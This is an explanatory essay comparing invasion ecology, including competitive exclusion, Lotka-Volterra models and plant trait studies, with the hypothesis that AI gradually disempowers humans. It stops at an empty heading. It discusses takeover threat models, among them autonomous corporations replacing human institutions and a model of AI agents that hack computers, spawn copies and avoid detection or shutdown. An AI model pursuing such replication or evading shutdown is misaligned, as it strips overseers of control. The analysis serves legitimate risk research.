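# When Newcomers Displace Incumbents: Invasion Ecology and Gradual Human Disempowerment by AI

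## What is being compared, and why?

Invasion ecology is the branch of biology that studies species living outside the places where they evolved. People constantly move plants and animals around the world, some on purpose and many by accident. Only a few of these newcomers spread and seriously harm the incumbents, the species that were there before them. Much of the field is an attempt to explain why only those few succeed.

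Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state gradually, without a coup or sudden seizure of power by machines, as AI systems take over roles that people now fill. A role here means a function that someone or something gets support for performing, such as drafting contracts or deciding benefit claims.

In both a biological invasion and the gradual disempowerment of humans by AI, a newcomer enters a setting where others already hold the resources and displaces them. Writers on AI risk have noticed this similarity, but they tend to give it only a sentence or two, which is too little to tell whether anything ecologists have learned about newcomers applies to AI.

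### How an invasion proceeds

Ecologists divide an invasion into stages. The first is transport, when something carries an organism beyond its native range. *Genomic Insights Into Early‐Stage Selective Filtering During the Transport Stage* attributes most marine introductions to ships, which carry organisms on their hulls and in ballast water, the water they take on for stability and later discharge. The next stage is introduction, when the organism is released into the new environment. The population becomes established if it grows large enough to sustain itself, and it spreads if its range then expands. The ecologists Kolar and Lodge added a last stage, impact, for the newcomer's effects on its surroundings.

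Much later work builds on a framework by Blackburn and colleagues, which describes the barriers a species has to get past along this path. *Evolutionary dynamics of tree invasions* summarises them as geography, captivity or cultivation, survival, reproduction, dispersal and the wider environment. The framework also covers invasions that fail and populations that boom and then collapse.

A species that succeeds at one stage of invasion may fail at the next, because each stage has its own conditions and, as *Invasion strategies in round goby (Neogobius melanostomus)* describes it, its own independent probability of failure. The Altai mountains hemmed in the native range of the harlequin ladybird, an Asian beetle, until people shipped it abroad to eat pests, a use that, according to *Ten years of invasion*, made its global spread possible. Crossing the mountains in a shipment required none of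 the qualities that the beetle needs to breed in a strange climate. If a species had a 50% chance of passing each of four stages, it would have a one in sixteen chance of passing all four. Real odds vary between species, but *The role of life history traits in mammalian invasion success* stresses that some introduced populations never establish and some established ones never become invasive.

Sometimes what helps a newcomer establish also limits the damage it does. In a mathematical model in *Ecological and genetic effects of introduced species on their native competitors* (2012), newcomers that competed only weakly with the natives established easily, but they had weak effects and took a long time to drive a native competitor extinct. The native's expected time to extinction was shortest when competition was of intermediate strength.

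Real invasions are less tidy than these stages. The round goby researchers complain that few field data test the sequence, and that establishment is hard to tell from spread because a population can go through a lag before it expands. The Blackburn framework identifies where an invasion can fail but doesn't explain how a species moves from one stage to the next.

The same caution applies to AI adoption. A company that tries an AI system on its customer complaints has made an introduction. Whether the company keeps the system, whether other companies follow, and whether any clerk loses a role as a result are separate questions.

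### How people might stop being needed

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well, though nothing guarantees this. One reason they do is that people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other is that these systems cannot run without people, which gives whoever is in charge a reason to keep people fed, trained and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence is easy to underestimate because it has always been present.

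Their economic example is a cup of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it because customers have money, and customers have money mainly because somebody needs their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed around 60% for over a century. States similarly depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and soldiers and officials can refuse orders.

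Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could substitute for people in nearly all thinking work, leaving them much less to move on to. Several pressures favor replacing people with AI. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose to a rival that does not. Anyone with enough computing power can run another copy of an AI system, while a human expert takes years to train. Employing people brings payroll taxes and safety rules that mostly don't apply to AI. And once people expect a skill to lose its value, they stop investing in it, which makes the loss come sooner.

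As the need for people shrinks, so does the pressure to serve them. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if the state redistributes those profits, citizens come to depend on it, which gives the state leverage over them and leaves them with none in return. Losses in one system can spread to the others, since companies can use economic power to lobby and to shape public opinion. The process ends with people unable to command resources or influence outcomes, though Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss, in which people may stay rich, from an absolute one, in which they cannot meet basic needs.

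No AI system has to want any of this. It is enough that managers, ministers and customers each respond to their own incentives.

The argument relies on reasoning illustrated with historical examples, and some of its steps are better supported than others. The best evidence that rulers' need for their citizens matters comes from rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and can be less answerable to citizens they barely tax. These states suggest that the tie between rulers and ruled weakens as the need shrinks, but they still need people to staff their police and armies, so they can't show what happens when the need disappears entirely. The argument also depends heavily on AI improving until it is the better option almost everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies uninterrupted technological progress as a premise that accounts of this kind share. If progress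 stalled, people could still lose a good many roles, but the argument's final conclusion would no longer follow.

The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe also differs in structure from a textbook invasion. When two birds compete for seeds, each eats what the other might have eaten. In their account, people lose out because a third party that decides whom to support, such as an employer, a customer or a ministry, stops needing them. This is closer to a plant changing its pollinator than to birds competing for seeds.

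### Who has made the comparison

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, trace the worry about uncontrollable machines back to Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to "take control" at some stage and remarked that there would be no question of their dying. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quoted an explicitly ecological version of the worry from the roboticist Hans Moravec. According to Moravec, northern placental mammals eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years after a land bridge joined the Americas. He thought superior robots would do the same to people by bidding up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live.

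Moravec's prediction was for a completely free marketplace, which Moravec conceded does not exist. Governments collect taxes, and they could use the proceeds of robot labour to support people, "perhaps for a long while".

Critch and Krueger's own scenario is closer to gradual disempowerment. In it, autonomous corporations replace human institutions, move into mining, drilling and forestry, and eventually sustain an economy with no people in it. Humanity then has nothing to trade and loses its leverage over the corporations. This argument is economic and doesn't draw on ecology. Elsewhere in their report, they do use biology, comparing people facing a sufficiently capable AI to animals that cannot contend with human industry.

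The phrase "invasive species" comes from Hendrycks (2023). *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* concludes that natural selection will produce AI systems that act like an invasive species, leaving people "a displaced, second-class species". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats the comparison. Hendrycks does better than most by naming the conditions natural selection needs and checking whether AI systems meet them. But those are conditions for evolution among AI systems. Invasion is a different process, because a species can displace another without evolving, and evolution doesn't always lead to displacement.

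AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* presents a related argument, along with criticisms of it. The argument is that people dominate other animals because people are more intelligent, so something more intelligent than people would dominate people. One reply is that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but have not dominated moths in any obvious sense. The argument is missing a step, because intelligence must also give its owner an advantage in getting something both parties want.

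Calling a newcomer an invader is not enough to predict whether it will do harm. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011) compares extraterrestrial visitors to invasive species. They might do great damage because nothing on Earth has defences against them, or they might do none because they fill a niche that no species on Earth occupies.

Ecologists disagree about what "invasive" means. According to *A review on invasions by parasites with complex life cycles*, the usual definition of an invasive species includes negative effects on the new environment, but researchers still debate whether measurable impact should be part of it. In the mammal study, a species counts as invasive if its range grows dramatically after it establishes. Calling AI invasive may therefore mean only that many people have started using it, or it may mean that AI does harm, in which case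 anyone who uses the word is assuming what is in dispute.

### Matching the parts

To judge a comparison, we first need to know which parts correspond. Crawley and Tanaka (2026) match some of them in *Ecology of AI Agents*, which models AI agents that break into computers and set up more agents. Their unit is an active AI system that can help add others. Copying a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, adds nothing to the population unless another active system results. A unit leaves the population when it exhausts its computing budget or loses access to resources, or when someone detects it or shuts it down. AI systems do not normally enter an accounts department by hacking, but this way of counting them is a sensible place to start.

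| In ecology | Candidate in the AI case | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Species | A lineage: AI systems that share an inherited design, such as one model family | Doubtful: the real competitor may be a firm or person using AI |
| Resource (food, light, space) | The pay and authority that go with a role; further back, energy, land and computing power | Fair, but the pay goes to the system's owner |
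| Habitat | An industry, a firm or a public agency | Fair, but people can redesign it |
| Reproduction | Another active copy, or another customer who adopts the system | Partial: in ordinary business a person usually decides |
| Death | For AI, shutdown or replacement; for people, loss of a role | Doubtful: people outlive their roles, and someone can restart a stored model |

It is doubtful that "species" is the right term for AI, because it is unclear who is competing with whom. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) treats people and AI agents as two species competing for finite resources, but only on the assumption that the agents pursue their own survival. Where agents serve their users, people compete with each other, and some have better tools. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with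 autonomous agents. In that case, people working alone lose to teams that include other people.

The term "death" poses a more serious problem. An animal population shrinks when its members die faster than they breed, and ecologists can count the survivors. But a translator who loses a job to software is still alive and still votes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any real say in where civilisation goes, a loss that would not show up in a census. Any ecological result stated in numbers of organisms therefore needs to be restated in shares of roles or influence, which are much harder to count, and some results may no longer hold.

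### A test for borrowed findings

An ecological finding carries over to AI when the mechanism that produces it has a working counterpart there. Testing this means identifying the mechanism and the conditions it needs, then checking whether those conditions hold for AI. *Invasion triangle* (Perkins, Leger and Nowak, 2011) suggests where the conditions may lie. It covers the newcomer's attributes, the community already living at the site, and the physical environment, with outside influences such as climate change acting on all three. For AI, that means looking at how capable the systems are, and also at the people and rules already in place and at costs and infrastructure.

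A failed test would remove one reason for expecting harm from AI, but it would not show that AI is harmless. Kulveit and colleagues' argument never relied on invasion ecology, so it would still need a separate answer. Passing the test does not prove that displacement will happen, since other forces may hold it back.

Crawley and Tanaka's model is a good case for testing the comparison. Some cooperative species shrink below a critical population size and grow above it, because members do better in larger groups. For the same mechanism to work in AI agents, a group's success at adding members must rise with its size, and losses must not rise fast enough to cancel the gain. Crawley and Tanaka assume that each agent's risk of loss stays constant and that computing power does not run short, though they acknowledge that a larger group might be easier to detect. Under those assumptions, the finding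 applies to agents that recruit other agents, but not to payroll software, however capable, that adds copies only when customers buy them.

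## When does a newcomer push an incumbent out?

When two species live on the same resource in the same way, the one with even a small advantage eventually takes all of it. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion. The Soviet biologist Gause described the classic demonstration in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934). He kept two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal that eats bacteria, in small vessels at a constant temperature and gave them fresh food every day. On its own, each species grew to a stable level. When they shared a vessel, both grew for five to eight days, until they were eating everything Gause supplied. After that, *P. aurelia* kept gaining, and *P. caudatum* dwindled until none remained.

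Gause attributed the result to turnover. He removed and destroyed a fixed fraction of the animals every day to count them. Both species lost the same proportion, but *P. aurelia* multiplied faster, so it replaced its own losses and also took food that *P. caudatum* needed to replace its own. Its share of the population grew a little with each day's removal.

A different setting or competitor could change the outcome. *The influence of biologically conditioned media* (Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov, 1934) reports experiments in which *P. caudatum* multiplied faster, while *P. aurelia* coped better with waste products. Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, a textbook summary of Gause's work, describes *P. caudatum* coexisting with another relative, *P. bursaria*, which ate mainly yeast and left the floating bacteria to *P. caudatum*.

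### Two competitors in equations

Gause was testing a prediction from what ecologists now call the Lotka-Volterra model, after the mathematicians Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. Let I be the number of incumbents and N the number of newcomers. Then:

Growth per head of the incumbent = r(1 − a_II I − a_IN N)

Growth per head of the newcomer = q(1 − a_NN N − a_NI I)

Here r and q are the two species' growth rates without crowding, and the four a's measure the effects of crowding. a_II is how much each incumbent slows the growth of its own kind, and a_IN is how much each newcomer slows the incumbents' growth. In the newcomer's equation, a_NN is how much each newcomer slows the growth of its own kind, and a_NI is how much each incumbent slows the newcomers' growth.

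We can predict the outcome without solving the equations by asking whether each species can increase when it is rare and the other already fills the place. Incumbents on their own grow until 1 − a_II I reaches zero, at I = 1/a_II. If a handful of newcomers then arrives, too few to crowd anyone, their growth per head is q(1 − a_NI/a_II), which is positive when a_NI is smaller than a_II. So newcomers get in if the incumbents hold back their own kind more than they hold back the newcomers. By the same reasoning, a few surviving incumbents can recover among newcomers if a_IN is smaller than a_NN.

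If both conditions hold, neither species disappears, because each one grows whenever it becomes rare. The growth rates r and q do not appear in the conditions, so breeding faster changes how soon the outcome is reached but not what it is. The test is also useful beyond these equations because, according to *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology*, it does not depend on how well they approximate the real dynamics.

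Ecologists usually express the two conditions through two other quantities. Niche overlap, written ρ, compares the crowding between species with the crowding within them:

ρ = √(a_IN a_NI / (a_II a_NN))

The newcomer's fitness ratio, F, compares how badly crowding of any kind hurts the incumbent with how badly it hurts the newcomer:

F = √(a_II a_IN / (a_NN a_NI))

Multiplying the two gives ρF = a_IN/a_NN, and dividing them gives ρ/F = a_NI/a_II. The incumbent can therefore recover when ρF is below 1, and the newcomer can get in when ρ/F is below 1. Both persist when

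ρ < F < 1/ρ

The ecologist Peter Chesson derives the same inequality from a model of animals that share several foods. In *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance*, he gives the example of an overlap of 2/3, where a species must be more than one and a half times as fit as its competitor to exclude it. If the overlap is complete, any fitness advantage is enough.

### Three cases

The table sets a_II and a_NN to 1, so that each species on its own levels off at 1.

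| a_IN | a_NI | Overlap ρ | Fitness ratio F | Both persist if F is between | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 1.12 | 0.45 and 2.24 | Coexistence |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 0.69 and 1.44 | The newcomer excludes the incumbent |
| 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.25 | 0.96 | No such range | Whoever arrives first keeps the place |

If the newcomer's effect on the incumbent is 0.5 and the incumbent's effect on the newcomer is 0.4, both species stop growing when I + 0.5N = 1 and N + 0.4I = 1, which gives I = 0.625 and N = 0.75. The incumbent survives but permanently loses more than a third of its former numbers. If the newcomer's effect on it rises to 0.8, the incumbent settles at 0.29, and at 0.9 it settles at 0.16. So incumbents can lose most of what they had well before they reach the model's threshold for exclusion.

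With values of 1.2 and 0.4, the newcomer still gets in, but a small incumbent population among many newcomers now shrinks instead of recovering. The newcomer population ends at 1 and the incumbent population at 0.

With competition coefficients of 1.2 and 1.3, neither species can increase when rare, and which species is already established matters much more than the slight difference in fitness. If the two have equal growth rates, the newcomer wins only when it starts with more than 1.5 times as many members as the incumbent. Newcomers arriving a few at a time always fail, but a large number arriving just after something has removed the incumbents could succeed.

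This last case needs an overlap above 1, meaning that the species limit each other more than they limit themselves. Chesson's food-sharing model cannot produce it, because overlap there only runs from 0 to 1. The species must also affect each other in some way besides eating the same food, such as poisoning the soil for others. Ecologists call the lasting effects of arrival order "priority effects", and *Character displacement or priority effects* likewise attributes them to competition that is stronger between species than within them.

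### The most damaging combination

*Plant invasions and the niche* (MacDougall, Gilbert and Levine, 2009) applies this framework to invasions. A plant can establish itself by using something the residents leave unused, even if it is less fit than they are, or by being better at getting what they already use. Only plants with a fitness advantage go on to dominate, and the damage is worst when that advantage is large and the newcomer uses much of what the residents use.

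A newcomer whose niche differs from the incumbents' can establish easily and still do little harm. In laboratory communities of bacteria, *Niche and fitness differences determine invasion success and impact* found that invaders established better and grew to larger populations the more their niches differed from those of the residents. But the same difference protects the residents. MacDougall and colleagues note that most introduced species that establish stay at low density, and they infer that niche differences are usually large enough for coexistence. Sometimes the incumbent has the advantage, as in the oak savanna studied in *A native annual forb locally excludes a closely related introduced species*.

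Looking at the wrong resource can make us misjudge how much species overlap. Some invasive plants take nitrogen from the air, and MacDougall and colleagues point out that they often harm their neighbours by growing tall on that nitrogen and shading them. These plants compete with their neighbours for light, even though they appear to have a niche of their own because their neighbours cannot take nitrogen from the air.

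### Does being first protect the incumbent?

Delory, Weidlich and colleagues (2019), in *The exotic species Senecio inaequidens pays the price for arriving late*, sowed South African ragwort in greenhouse pots three weeks before, three weeks after or at the same time as native grassland plants. They harvested everything 60 days after the first sowing. The ragwort did worse because it was sown last. Late seeds had only 39 days to grow, so in some pots the researchers sowed both the ragwort and the native plants on the later date, to separate the effect of arriving second from the effect of having less time.

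Arriving late hurts native plants as well as alien ones. In *Native and alien species suffer from late arrival*, Ferenc, Merkert and colleagues (2021) paired five alien annual plants with five native ones and grew them for 16 weeks. Compared with simultaneous sowing, aliens sown three weeks late produced 48.7% less plant matter, and natives sown late produced 64.7% less. Aliens sown first produced 45.6% more, while natives gained nothing from being sown first.

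Arrival order can also change which species is the stronger competitor. In *Priority effects can be explained by competitive traits*, the strongest competitors included grasses, legumes and other herbs when all the plants started together, but were all legumes when the plants arrived in sequence. In *Consequences of phenological shifts are determined by the number of generations*, one species of flour beetle could exclude another if it arrived early. *Experimental evaluation of ecological principles* found that early arrival could make up for lower fitness among strains of a gut bacterium. Those strains still coexisted, probably because the species lives on a wide range of foods. Strains of another gut bacterium, which lives only in the mucus layer, excluded each other.

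Most of these experiments are short, so they may not show whether an early advantage lasts. *Meta-analysis identifies native priority as a mechanism* pooled 29 results from 11 publications and found that sowing natives first suppressed invasive plants by more than 60%. The effect was not statistically significant in field experiments or in experiments that ran for more than six months. There may have been too few long trials to detect an effect, or being first may often only delay displacement.

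### From species to roles

We can apply the model to work by treating roles as the resource. Niche overlap then corresponds to how many of people's functions AI systems can also perform, and the fitness ratio to the relative cost of people and AI systems for equal output. If an AI system reviews a contract as well as a lawyer does at half the price, the ratio for that role is 2.

An average over many roles can mislead, however, because an AI system that handles contracts cheaply has no advantage in a role it cannot fill. Imagine ten equally paid roles and employers who always choose the cheaper option. If AI can do seven of the roles for less, people keep the other three, whether AI costs half as much as they do or a hundredth as much. If AI can do all ten, it takes them all even if it is only 1% cheaper. Gause explained the survival of closely related species in much the same way. Nature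 offers many niches with different conditions, and a species that loses in one can win in another.

Gradual disempowerment depends on AI displacing people from nearly every role in society. Kulveit and colleagues expect "more competitive machine alternatives to humans in almost all societal functions", including decision-making, art and companionship. AI would also have to take these roles at roughly the same time. If people kept a large refuge, meaning many roles that AI had not taken, the economy and the state would still need people, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need is much of what keeps institutions responsive to them.

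They argue for this overlap but do not measure it. Their main reason is that AI, unlike earlier machines, can take over both a task and the judgement behind it, which people would otherwise move into. Another reason to expect high overlap is that companies build AI systems to do work that somebody already pays for, whereas a plant arrives with whatever traits it happened to evolve. It is therefore only weakly reassuring that most introduced plants stay harmless.

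None of this shows how close to complete the overlap will get, or whether people will lose the last roles as easily as the first. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate their argument with a simplified model, but they assume that the share of tasks only people can do falls to zero within a fixed time, so the model is not evidence that it will. The model's wage path is more informative, because wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, healthy wages in the early years would not show that people have a lasting refuge.

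Even a role that only people can fill may not protect them. Kulveit and colleagues, like Moravec, suggest that machines could price people out of land, energy and raw materials. A care worker might then keep the job but be unable to pay the rent. The harm would come through a different resource from the one that seemed to keep the competitors apart, as it did through light in the case of the nitrogen-fixing plants.

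The question of who can increase when rare is also useful for occupations. Counting the translators who still have work describes the present, but to judge whether exclusion is coming, we would ask whether a few people could re-enter translation and make a living if AI were doing nearly all of it. They could if some clients always wanted a human translator, but probably not if the training courses had closed and every deadline was set for machine speed.

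People have the advantage of being first. Offices, laws and professional habits all fit human workers, and an AI system that arrives one task at a time may struggle against them. But an employer can replace a whole department in one step, removing the workers and installing the AI at the same time. In the 1.2 and 1.3 case, this kind of jump overturns the incumbent's hold. People then have to break into a workplace arranged around AI.

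Displacement doesn't require dismissals, either. Gause estimated the competition coefficients from how much each *Paramecium* ate, and with those values ρ and F both equal 1, so the basic model gives neither species an advantage. The daily removals favoured the species that replaced its losses faster. Workforces also lose people, through retirement and resignation. If an employer can fill a vacancy with AI in a day but needs months to recruit and train a person, AI could slowly take over a role for which the two are otherwise evenly matched.

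The model also implies two ways to protect people. Chesson's *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* (2000) distinguishes equalizing mechanisms, which reduce differences in fitness, from stabilizing ones, which make each species limit itself more than it limits its competitor. A tax on AI that narrows the cost gap is equalizing, while a rule that reserves some roles for people is stabilizing because it reduces the overlap between people and AI. If the overlap is complete, narrowing the gap without closing it only delays exclusion.

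### The puzzle of the plankton

Plankton appear to be an exception to competitive exclusion. Hutchinson (1961), in *The Paradox of the Plankton*, asked why so many species live together in well-mixed water that offers only a few resources. By Gause's reasoning, a few species should have driven out the rest. People might likewise be able to keep sharing roles with AI even where the two seem to overlap completely, but whether this hope is reasonable depends on how the plankton coexist.

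Hutchinson suggested, among other things, that the weather keeps changing the conditions before any species can eliminate its competitors. Later work found that competition among several species can also cause endless fluctuations, even in steady conditions. But fluctuations alone are not enough for species to coexist. In the fluctuating model that Chesson describes, two species coexist because each tends to recover after falling to low numbers. *Co-existence in phytoplankton*, a thesis on Hutchinson's solutions, adds that niche differences still matter when there is disturbance. Fluctuations would help people only if some of them favoured people. A power shortage might favour people for a month, but a steady fall in the cost of AI would not.

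Another possibility is that the species share less than they seem to. Girel and Richard (2026), in *Competitive exclusion and coexistence in a model with age-structured resource*, proved that two populations can coexist stably on a single resource if they exploit it at different ages, as when one predator takes young prey and another takes adults. Stable coexistence is impossible if one population's rate of exploitation is the same multiple of the other's at every age. A legal case also has stages, from the first pile of documents to the final hearing, and people and AI might divide them. They could not do so if AI outperformed people by the same factor at every stage.

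Species might also share the water because they are evenly matched. Chesson explains that this balance is unstable, since nothing helps a species recover once chance has made it rare. People and AI are unlikely to stay evenly matched for long anyway, because the cost and ability of AI systems keep changing.

The plankton example is therefore a reason to distrust claims that overlap is complete, since competitors that look alike can live quite differently. But it doesn't suggest that people would survive if the overlap really were complete and they were at a lasting disadvantage.

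### What the equations leave out

In all three cases above, each species can only harm the other, but in the first days of Gause's shared cultures, *P. caudatum* grew slightly better than it did alone, apparently because its competitor thinned the bacteria to a more suitable density. The benefit vanished as food ran short, and competition took over. AI tools could similarly make workers more productive at first and later replace them. Unlike *Paramecium*, however, people can trade with whoever outcompetes them, and the gains from trade may keep people employed in work that AI does better.

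The model also leaves out ownership. A *Paramecium* keeps the food it catches, but an AI system's earnings go to its owner. If AI took every role in an industry, people would count as excluded under the model, even though some of them might be richer than before. Whether the rest had any income would depend on who owned the systems.

The coefficients are also fixed, whereas people can change the terms on which they compete. *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that speeds up the loss of human influence and none that slows it. In the Lotka-Volterra model, this would amount to setting a_NN, the newcomer's limit on itself, to zero. The newcomer would grow without end, and the incumbent would lose however little the two overlapped. But the spread of AI could slow itself by raising the price of electricity and computer chips, or by provoking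 voters into restricting it.

People also act on what they expect. *Why do we need social singularity?* gives the example of a bank run, in which depositors ruin a sound bank because they believe it will fail. If people believe AI will take over a profession, students could stop training for it years before the technology is ready, or its members could organise and keep the role.

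## Which traits help newcomers, and do AI systems have them?

A fitness ratio measures the size of one competitor's advantage over another, but not its source. Ecologists look for the source in traits, which are measurable features of an organism such as its height or how many seeds it produces. If successful invaders tend to share certain traits, we can check whether AI systems have anything equivalent.

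Invasive plants share some traits. A 2010 meta-analysis of 117 studies compared 125 invasive plant species with 196 non-invasive ones. The invasive species had higher average values in all six groups of traits the analysis covered: physiology (such as the rate of photosynthesis), leaf area, the share of growth that goes into shoots, growth rate, size, and fitness (such as seed production).

To put leaf area and seed counts on the same scale, the meta-analysis expressed each difference as

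d = J × (invasive mean − non-invasive mean) / S

Here S is the pooled standard deviation, a measure of how much the plants vary, and J is a correction for small samples. If d is 1, the invasive species is ahead by about one standard deviation.

The six results are not independent, because the traits tend to go together. Plants whose leaves photosynthesise quickly for their weight usually grow fast, and fast-growing plants usually get large and produce many seeds. Researchers may also prefer to study the most conspicuous invaders, which would exaggerate the differences.

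Of the 117 studies, 111 compared invaders with native plants. Such comparisons can show what gives invaders an advantage over natives, but not why some aliens spread while others stayed harmless. If all aliens grew faster than natives, for example, invaders would too, but their growth rate wouldn't explain why they spread and other aliens didn't. Explaining that requires comparing invaders with non-invasive aliens, which only six studies did. They found clear differences only in size and fitness, though so few studies could easily miss others.

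The result also depends on which native plants are used for comparison. When the natives were species that are invasive elsewhere, none of the six groups of traits differed significantly. These traits may therefore belong to strong competitors in general.

A test that compares a leading AI model with human workers also compares an invader with a native. It may suggest why people would lose a role, but not why one AI product becomes established in an office while customers abandon another.

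### Common aliens and rare natives

Traits are only indirect evidence of competitive strength. Zhang and van Kleunen (2019), in *Common alien plants are more competitive than rare natives*, measured competition directly in 48 pairs of annual plants that grow in Germany. Each pair had one native and one naturalised alien, meaning an alien that sustains itself in the wild, and the species ranged from common to rare. The experiments used a response-surface design, which varies the numbers of both species to estimate how fast a plant multiplies without neighbours and how much neighbours of its own and the other species reduce that growth.

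Overall, the aliens were no more competitive than the natives. Common aliens outcompeted rare natives but not common ones. Differences in intrinsic growth rate, which is how fast a species multiplies when nothing crowds it, explained these results. The rate was higher in aliens than in natives, and higher in common species than in rare ones. Whether species were alien or common had no relation to how strongly the two in a pair suppressed each other.

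This may seem odd, because the growth rates r and q dropped out of the conditions for coexistence in the Lotka-Volterra model. They dropped out because that model measures crowding as a fraction of a species' growth. We can instead measure it as the amount of growth that each neighbour takes away, and multiply out the incumbent's equation:

Growth per head of the incumbent = r − b_II I − b_IN N

where b_II = r a_II and b_IN = r a_IN. For the newcomer, b_NN = q a_NN and b_NI = q a_NI. Niche overlap keeps the same value, but the newcomer's fitness ratio becomes

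F = (q/r) √(b_II b_IN / (b_NN b_NI))

If each neighbour reduces a plant's growth by a fixed amount, a faster-growing plant can tolerate more neighbours. Suppose crowding reduces the growth of two species by the same amount, but the newcomer multiplies twice as fast, so F is 2. With an overlap of 0.6, the two can coexist only if F is below 1.67, so the newcomer excludes the incumbent. They would have coexisted if their growth rates had been equal.

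Other experiments also suggest that some natives are harder to displace than others. In *Local native species with global naturalization success can be strong competitors*, Wei and van Kleunen grew aliens alone and alongside natives in an experiment with 29 species. Aliens grew less well beside natives that had naturalised widely in other parts of the world, and this mattered more than how common the alien was in Germany.

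Li, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Invasive‐plant traits, native‐plant traits, and their divergences as invasion factors*, planted each of three invaders with each of ten natives from the Qinling Mountains in China. The winner depended on the pair. One native, the weed *Chenopodium album*, beat all three invaders. The invaders' traits alone explained about 10% of the variation in the results. Adding the natives' traits, the differences between invader and native traits, and their interactions raised this to about 37%. Each pair had only three pots, so the individual results are shaky, but an invader's traits alone clearly do little to predict which natives it will beat.

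### Being different or being better

A trait can help a newcomer by making it different from the residents, which lowers niche overlap, or by making it better than they are, which raises the fitness ratio.

Wong, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Trait-mediated competition drives an ant invasion and alters functional diversity*, tried to find out whether the red imported fire ant succeeds in Hong Kong by being different from resident ants or by being better than them. They trapped ants in 61 grassland plots, each four metres square, and put out slices of chicken sausage to see which species took them. For most traits, they calculated the gap between the fire ant and the resident species in two ways. One kept the direction of the gap, and the other ignored it, so that a resident 2 mm longer than the fire ant counted the same as one 2 mm shorter. Fire ants should be most numerous where the gap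 is large in either direction if being different helps, and where it is large and in their favour if being better helps.

Body size helped the fire ants by making them different from the residents, as they were more numerous where the residents were either larger or smaller. Head width seemed to help by making them better competitors. They did well where their heads were wider than the residents', and an ant's head holds the muscles it uses to tear food. A more carnivorous diet had a similar effect. Fire ants monopolised 72% of the baits in the plots they had invaded.

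Heat tolerance showed both patterns, and here the residents had the advantage. The fire ants were the strongest competitors for food, but when the sun heated a bait and they abandoned it, residents that could stand more heat moved in.

The evidence is observational, so cause and effect may be partly reversed. Fire ants could have already driven out the residents with wide heads, leaving those with narrow ones. Researchers also disagree about whether fire ants cause declines or mainly benefit from disturbance.

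An experiment in Missouri gives firmer evidence that being different helps. *Phylogenetic and functional distinctiveness explain alien plant population responses to competition* (Levin, Crandall and colleagues, 2020) reports on 14 alien plant species that the researchers followed for two growing seasons, clipping away all other species in some plots. Aliens only distantly related to their neighbours suffered less from competition. But the pattern disappeared when the researchers compared each alien with every plant on the 800-hectare field station instead of with the plants beside it.

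The same warning about scale applies to work. An AI system may have little in common with the workforce as a whole and still do exactly what one department does.

### Do invaders become better competitors?

Plants use some of their energy to defend themselves against the insects that eat them. In 1995, the ecologists Blossey and Nötzold proposed that when a plant species spreads to a place without those insects, it will evolve to put less energy into defence and more into growth, and so become a stronger competitor than its ancestors.

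*Meta-analysis reveals evolution in invasive plant species but little support* (Felker-Quinn, Schweitzer and Bailey, 2013) tested this idea with 27 studies. Each study grew plants from a species' home range and its new range under the same conditions, so any differences were genetic. Plants from the new range grew more vigorously when they had no competitors. On average, however, their defences were no weaker, they put no more into reproduction, and they did no better when they had to compete. Only five studies tested competition directly, so the analysis could have missed a modest improvement.

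The plants had evolved, but in no consistent direction. Felker-Quinn and colleagues mention that 70% of 23 annual species introduced to New South Wales changed in height or leaf form over about 150 years. Most of the species that changed in height became shorter, probably because short plants lose less water in a dry climate.

Many other ideas about invasions have also done poorly in tests. In *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining*, Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues (2012) counted how often published tests supported six well-known hypotheses, which did not include evolved competitive ability.

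| Hypothesis | What it predicts | Tests | Tests that support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasional meltdown | Invaders make it easier for other invaders to follow | 30 | 77% |
| Novel weapons | Invaders gain from a harmful trait that the residents have never met | 23 | 74% |
| Enemy release | Invaders succeed because their enemies are absent | 106 | 54% |
| Biotic resistance | Diverse communities resist invaders better | 129 | 29% |
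| Tens rule | About 10% of species pass each stage of an invasion | 74 | 28% |
| Island susceptibility | Islands are easier to invade than continents | 9 | 11% |

The three best-supported hypotheses all concern how an invader interacts with its new surroundings, while the other three concern only the invader or only the place. The percentages don't measure the size of the effects, and all the tests of the novel weapons hypothesis were on land plants.

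Support for the hypotheses also fell over time. For invasional meltdown, the share of supportive tests was 41 percentage points lower in recent studies than in early ones. Jeschke and colleagues suggest that researchers may first study an effect in the species where it is strongest and turn to other species later. Early evidence about AI at work could be skewed for the same reason, since people tend to try a new system first where they expect it to do well.

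### Copying, speed and price

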